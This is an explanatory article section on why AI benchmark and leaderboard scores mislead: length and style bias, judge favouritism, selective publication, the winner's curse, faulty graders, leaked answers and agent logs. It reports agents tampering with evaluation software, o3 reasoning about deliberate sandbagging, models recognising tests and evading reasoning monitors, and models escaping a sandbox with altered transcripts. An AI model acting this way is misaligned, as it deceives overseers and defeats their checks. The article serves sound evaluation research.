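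The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalizing large length effects in the regression reduced the prediction to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% with ordinary changes to the requested length.

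### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to human votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(left model wins) = logistic(β_left − β_right + γ · Z)

Z holds the differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 520 tokens against 500 counts for little and 40 against 20 counts for a lot. The scores β then describe the models with style held equal. These are some of the ranks before and after the adjustment:

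| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Adjusting for one feature therefore also removes part of the effect of anything correlated with it. LMSYS acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so adjusting for length may also remove part of the effect of good explanations.

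The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which affects the vote. Length is therefore better described as a mediator, Dubois and colleagues' term, than as a confounder, LMSYS's term. If the platform picks models at random, the unadjusted scores estimate the total effect of the model on votes. Style control estimates a direct effect instead. Because lengths are not assigned at random, anything that affects both length and votes can bias that estimate, even when models are.

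LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and formatting to deal with this. Arena's later adjustment for sentiment is still observational. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, and the same caution applies to it.

### Whether length is part of quality

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length alone did not explain the AI judge's preferences. GPT-4's answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy. Answers padded with loosely related details also lost, while answers with more relevant information won.

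Hu and colleagues also had people judge answers GPT-4 wrote when told to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical. The first three columns give win rates against GPT-4's standard answers. For the last column, they had GPT-4 write new reference answers in five length bands and compared each answer with a reference from the same band.

| Instruction | People | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled | People, similar length |
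|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because it moved the judge's results further from people's votes. But length control is meant to estimate the preference at equal length, so the last column is the fairer comparison. In all three rows, the length-controlled figures are closer to that column than the raw ones are.

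They can still be badly wrong. In the third row, people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers even to references of similar length, but length control left them with no advantage. Here the adjustment seems to have removed real quality. (The references may have suffered from being written to a set length, which would exaggerate the advantage.)

Editing answers is another way to separate length from content. *RATE* (2024) does this for reward models, which score answers during training. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than comparing one with the original, cancels side effects of rewriting such as corrected typos. By this measure, much of reward models' apparent preference for length may come from other differences between long and short answers.

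Other evidence suggests that judges do overvalue presentation. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges put style above factual accuracy and safety. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. A short answer can be less useful, but few readers would prefer a longer one that is false.

Whether to adjust for length depends on what the ranking is for. A person choosing a chatbot may want the explanations that make answers longer, and unadjusted votes reflect how much voters value them. A researcher who suspects that a new training method merely makes a model wordier needs an estimate of how models compare when their answers are equally long.

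### Biases that judges share

AI judges have biases besides a preference for longer answers. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, analysed MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 judged. They added terms to a Bradley-Terry model for answer position, answer length and favouritism towards models from the judge's own company. They estimated that the judge favoured longer answers and answers in second position. The favouritism term was the largest at 0.411, enough to raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The corrected and uncorrected rankings disagreed on about a tenth of model pairs.

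The favouritism estimate is the weakest of the three. If GPT-4 tends to pick OpenAI's models, it may be biased or those models may be better, and we can't tell which from one judge's votes alone. Katoch and colleagues also report that models from the judge's company received the largest upward corrections, even though removing favouritism should have lowered their scores.

Using several judges helps if their errors differ. Suppose that judge j's score for an answer is

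J_j = a_j × Q + b_j × C + noise

where Q is the answer's quality and C is some other feature, such as wordiness. Averaging many judges removes the noise, but if most of them like wordy answers, the average will too. C is a confounder here because it makes the judges agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate Q from C using only the judges' scores. They take the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows which judges are related once the others are held fixed, and split it into two parts:

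Θ = S − L

S is mostly zeros and represents direct links between particular judges. L has a simple structure that represents a few hidden causes, each affecting many judges at once. One version of the method treats the strongest hidden cause as quality and weights the judges accordingly. Another uses groups of judges whose scores are independent once the hidden causes are known. Across 12 public benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

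That version of CARE takes the strongest hidden cause to be quality, but the mathematics does not establish this. If all the judges respond more to wordiness than to quality, CARE will rank answers by wordiness. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking with a small set of human ratings when this is a risk. Their proof for this version also assumes that the hidden causes affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns. If a bias influenced each judge in proportion to quality's influence on that judge, the method could not separate the two.

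### Calibrating a judge with trusted labels

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) have a cheap judge score every answer and a more expensive, more trusted source label a small share of them. They use the labelled answers to fit a curve f that converts the judge's score S into the expected label Y. The curve is not allowed to fall as the score rises, and it can account for features X such as answer length. If the judge gives long answers eight out of ten but their trusted labels average six, a curve that accounts for length converts the eight to about six.

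A curve fitted to one model's answers may be wrong for another's. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect some trusted labels for each new model and test whether the average error is zero:

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

If it is not, they refit the curve or decline to report a score.

An experiment applied this method to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems, each a model with its own instructions. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. One system was instructed to be unhelpful. The curve overestimated its score by 0.31, and the test detected the error.

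However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than from people. The experiment is good evidence that a cheap judge can substitute for an expensive one, but it would not detect a bias that the two judges share. It also covers only five systems, which make ten pairs.

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate systems without generating new answers, by reweighting another system's logged answers. Reweighting worked in the router example because there were only two models to choose from. Here each system produces an entire text, and one system rarely writes what another would have written. Reweighting ranked 38% to 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing.

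### Publishing the best of many variants

Even unbiased votes can produce a misleading leaderboard if developers choose which scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 variants privately on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten privately between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

Picking the best of several variants selects for luck as well as quality, as with Roth's tabular models. If ten variants are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The expected excess is 0.56 points for two variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

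As a test, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

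LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so chance could explain the difference in their scores. This is true, but choosing the higher score takes advantage of such chance differences.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

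Much of this disagreement is about how many votes each variant receives and whether the variants differ in quality. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 20 points too high. More votes per variant would reduce this excess. A larger gain requires variants that differ in quality, and part of that gain then reflects a better model.

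LMArena adds that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, and that new votes soon shrink the error. The programmer Simon Willison found the first argument disappointing, since a developer can release whichever variant scored highest. The second argument is stronger, because if a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes should roughly halve the error. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

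Private testing also gives developers users' prompts, which they can train on. When Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, which has similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment resembles training on the test task, and whether the gain counts as distortion depends on how closely Arena prompts match a user's own.

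### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many model variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants it would take for a published lead to lose statistical significance.

The answer depends on how alike the variants are, because variants that fail on the same items leave less room for luck. If the errors have correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ten variants and a standard error of 1 point, it falls from 1.54 points at ρ = 0 to 1.1 at 0.46 and 0.4 at 0.92. (On Chatbot Arena, each variant gets its own votes, so the errors should be closer to independent.)

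Yang and Chen found both of these correlations in the same family of Qwen2.5 models, using an average of MMLU and GSM8K scores. The correlation was 0.46 when they imagined drawing new items, and 0.92 when they imagined drawing new MMLU subjects. Because GSM8K has only 1,319 items, compared with MMLU's 14,042, it contributes 91% of the random error in the average. The variants' results were less alike on GSM8K than on MMLU, so the first correlation is low.

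For each lead, the method gives a curve relating the number of hidden variants the lead can survive to the correlation between them. One lead might survive 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but the same minimum might not be enough for 27. The curve applies only to a fixed set of variants, so it does not cover a developer who uses each benchmark result to design the next variant.

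Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the higher model's lead was significant in only three, even before any correction for hidden variants. One of those three leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three variants. Moving up one place is therefore almost never good evidence of a better model. This does not show that the whole ranking is noise, because neighbouring models are the hardest to separate.

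### The winner's curse

A top score tends to be too high even if every developer submits only one model, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this bias by resampling the benchmark's tasks.

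They repeatedly draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement, and see which model wins each draw. They then compare the winner's score in the draw with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The estimated excess is

b = √(m/N) × average(score in the draw − score on the full benchmark)

Each draw uses fewer than N tasks because the usual method, which draws N, can fail when several models are almost tied. Smaller samples are noisier, so the square root scales the result back to the full number of tasks.

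On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models shared the lead at 79.2%. Subtracting the estimated excess of 0.9 points lowers both scores to 78.3%. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled rankings, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in a top group whose order could not be determined from the benchmark.

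Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. This is good evidence that the method removes most of the effect of luck in which tasks are drawn. It cannot remove the effect of leaked answers, because a model that has memorised some of the tasks will do well on them whenever they are drawn.

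Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent the winner's curse. Adding tasks reduces it, but slowly. When several models are about equally good, halving the amount by which the top score is inflated takes about four times as many tasks, so SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,000 tasks instead of 500.

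## Evidence from records of agent runs

Adding tasks to SWE-bench Verified would reduce the effect of luck on scores, but it wouldn't show how the models solved the tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests agents, which might read files, run programs, look things up and rewrite the code several times to fix one software bug. A program then grades only the final version, as a pass or a fail.

An agent's score has more causes than the score of a model that answers a single question. It depends on which tools the agent has, how long it can work, how much of its earlier work it can still see, whether it can look up the answer, and whether the grader recognises a correct solution. But agent runs also provide more evidence, because the test software can record every step.

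### One model on two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% on the standard setup. Astra's lead over Argon was 20.5 points on the standard setup and 2.5 points with adapters, where neither model had much room to do better.

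The setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier model at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

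| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points on the standard setup but less than one point with the adapter. The effect of reasoning effort on this benchmark therefore depends on the setup, and a tester who used only one setup could not tell how much effort matters on the other.

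In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. Its researchers read records of some of the model's attempts and noticed that it was working out the game afresh at every move, which suggested a memory problem. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning, replaced the dropped messages with summaries and ran the model again. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

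This is good evidence that the setup had lowered the model's score, because the rerun tested an explanation that came from the records. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for the later model show the same pattern.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard setup without any provider's special settings so that comparisons are fair. It now publishes both standard scores and adapter scores. The standard scores compare models under identical conditions, while the adapter scores compare each model together with the software its company built for it, which is closer to what customers use.

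### What a pass rate hides

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of records from well-known agent benchmarks and checked their findings against reports from safety organisations. Some agents passed without the ability the benchmark was meant to test, for example by finding the solution in a blog post. Others failed for reasons unrelated to ability. Tool errors accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests, and supplying a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. Graders also counted refusals as failures.

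All failures also count equally in a pass rate. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of a project.

Kirgis and colleagues closely studied one benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and has to follow the airline's written policy. The usual measure is the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed in all of several attempts, here five. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

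The researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They asked two language models whether each result deserved to pass, without revealing the grade, and then checked the tasks by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine the expected answer conflicted with the policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

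These averages imply that the agents reliably passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so half of the benchmark did almost nothing to distinguish good agents from bad ones. But the 40.0% is a score on a smaller test. The search started from tasks that agents failed, and removing failures raises an average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The manual check makes it unlikely that many sound tasks were removed this way. Finding out how well the agents would have done on the other 25 tasks would require repairing them and rerunning the agents.

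The records also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the benchmark, but in these tasks GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and break the policy.

### Faults in the grader

Suppose an agent really completes a share p of the tasks. The grader accepts a share s of its good solutions and a share f of its bad ones. The reported pass rate is then

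pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If p is 60%, s is 85% and f is 5%, the agent scores 53%. When two agents have the same s and f, grading multiplies the gap between them by s − f, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 8, but their order doesn't change. The order can change if one agent's solutions are more likely to match the form the grader accepts or to exploit its weaknesses.

Scoring errors have both understated and overstated agents' performance. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, overly strict margins led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Doing nothing can be the right response when a customer asks for something forbidden, but scores on such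 a test are hard to interpret unless readers know how well an idle agent does.

More capable agents could make f larger. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that tampered with the evaluation software so that it reported success. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement. If it is right, an AI grader would overrate Astra compared with other models.

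### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests, some of which check the fix while others check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

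OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

OpenAI examined the tests for the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, a solution to one task passes only if it contains a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description left out. A further 5.1% had other faults.

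The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those tasks could be passed only with knowledge of the hidden requirements, the highest score without it would be 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9% at the time. An audit of failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept bad solutions. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions.

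The first evidence of leaks came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Such tasks resemble the items in LeakScale because a model can't work out the hidden detail from programming ability alone. Solving one is therefore better evidence of exposure than solving an ordinary task, although a model might sometimes guess a name from common conventions.

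Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score rose in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Exposure could therefore produce a rise of that size without any improvement in ability, though OpenAI does not show that it did.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of it, for at least some tasks. Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the code word for word. A second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

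Such recall doesn't show how many points exposure added. OpenAI reports, without giving a figure, that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. Difficulty could confound this comparison, since widely discussed bugs may also be easier to fix. The findings justify dropping the benchmark, because nobody can tell how much of a new record comes from better programming. They give weaker support to OpenAI's further claim that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real-world ability.

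OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found some leaks there too, but they were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Answers found during the test

An agent can also come across a solution while it works. Kirgis and colleagues describe coding agents that found later versions of the code in a project's stored history. Angulo and colleagues, who call this acquired contamination, cite an experiment in which blocking access to later versions lowered scores. They point out that such a leak happens during a particular run. A benchmark's builders therefore can't guarantee that other people's tests will be free of it.

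Agents with web access can find published answer keys. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happened on six medical benchmarks. They used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and page visits they could inspect. A language model judged whether the pages it read contained the answer to the question. The last column covers only the questions for which the agent found an answer:

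| Benchmark | Answer found | Accuracy without web | Accuracy with web | Accuracy when answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 94.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 28.4% | 40.6% | 73.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 100% |
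| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% | 88.9% |

The second column sets an upper limit on how much found answers can have raised accuracy, because each can turn at most one wrong answer into a right one. On MedXpertQA, web access raised accuracy by 12 points, but the agent found the answer to less than 1% of the questions, so almost all of the gain must have come from something else, such as ordinary research. The limit is slightly too low if the detector missed some cases. On Medbullets, the detector caught 83.3% of the cases that people identified.

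Leaked answers probably affected the score more on MedMCQA. With web access, the agent scored 84.7% on the questions that weren't leaked. If it would have done as well on the 507 leaked questions without finding their answers, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score. If it would have got only 72.5% of them right, which was its overall accuracy without the web, the leaks added about 5.4 points. Both estimates assume that the leaked questions were as hard as the others.

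Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4%, the highest figure coming from a 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where its searches turned up no benchmark-related pages. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can have added at most two points. The rest of the gap may reflect other differences between the questions where it found such pages and those where it didn't.

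Differences of that kind also seem to have mattered on MedQA, where accuracy was 88.0% when a search returned benchmark-related pages and 92.8% when it didn't. A plausible explanation is that the agent searches longer on harder questions and so has more chances to come across such a page. Seeing one is unlikely to make the agent worse at medicine.

Comparing the agent's tentative answers just before and after it found a solution avoids this problem, because the question stays the same. On MedMCQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% in one step. This is good evidence that the agent used what it found. However, the rise is exaggerated because Wang and colleagues counted steps without a tentative answer as wrong.

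An agent can find many of a benchmark's answers online with little effect on its score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web access and 97% without, so it could already answer nearly all of them. Another agent, Valyu, found none of the MedQA answers, probably because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

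### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Kirgis and colleagues quote o3 reasoning that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly" to avoid a penalty for doing too well on physics questions. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In another case, o3 considered sandbagging but then answered honestly, so its score would match that of a model that had never considered it.

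A model that recognises it is being tested could score lower on tests of dangerous abilities and behave better on safety tests, where it might be more careful than it would be with real users. Newer models may be better at recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that the model detects when it is being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes written reasoning less reliable as evidence.

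A model's remark about being tested shows that it recognised the test, but not that this changed the outcome. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Measuring the effect requires changing how likely the model is to recognise the test while keeping the task the same.

One way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to make the test more realistic. Leaving out the word "evaluation" may not be enough. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a run of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in which the testers told agents that they were solving cybersecurity tasks but not that they were being evaluated. A model could easily guess that it was being tested, since such challenges are a familiar kind of exercise. Adding realistic files and messages would disguise the test better but could also make the task longer or harder, the same problem that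 affects edited questions.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model by finding a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when a prompt resembles a test, then weakening it while the model works. But the same pattern may also be involved in caution or in following instructions, and any change to internal activity can damage the model's performance in general.

An equally large change to an unrelated pattern can control for general damage, much like a control edit to a benchmark question. But it can't rule out that the first pattern also encoded the model's caution. If it did, changing that pattern would increase rule-breaking even in a model that had never noticed the test.

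### From an audit to a rerun

One clear case in the records, such as a test that rejects correct code or an agent that copied an answer, is enough to show that a problem exists. Counting the cases also puts an upper limit on how much they could have changed the score, as with the three answers from Humanity's Last Exam. Neither a case nor a count shows what the agent would have done without the problem. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against making causal claims from records alone, even after adjusting statistically for differences between tasks and models.

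An audit also depends on trustworthy records. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models under test for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. The developer had deliberately relaxed its safeguards for these runs, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this happens. But because transcripts can be altered, testers need some records that the agent can't reach.

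A rerun can measure an effect if it changes only the factor in question. Turning off web access removes legitimate research along with the answer keys, so the 12-point gain on MedXpertQA is not an estimate of leakage. A better rerun would block only the pages that contain answers.

OpenAI's rerun of ARC-AGI-3 both kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring that would take four setups: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Suppose keeping the reasoning alone had raised the score from 13.3% to 30%, and summarising old messages alone had raised it to 15%. The separate gains would total 18.4 points, and the remaining 6.6 points of the 25-point improvement would come from combining the changes.

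Agents' results also vary between attempts, so a single rerun may be too noisy to reveal a small effect. Suppose that, in a rerun with a source of answers blocked, 6% of 500 tasks change from pass to fail and 4% change from fail to pass. The score falls by two points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain the drop. If most of the changes are random variation between attempts, running each setup five times would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points.
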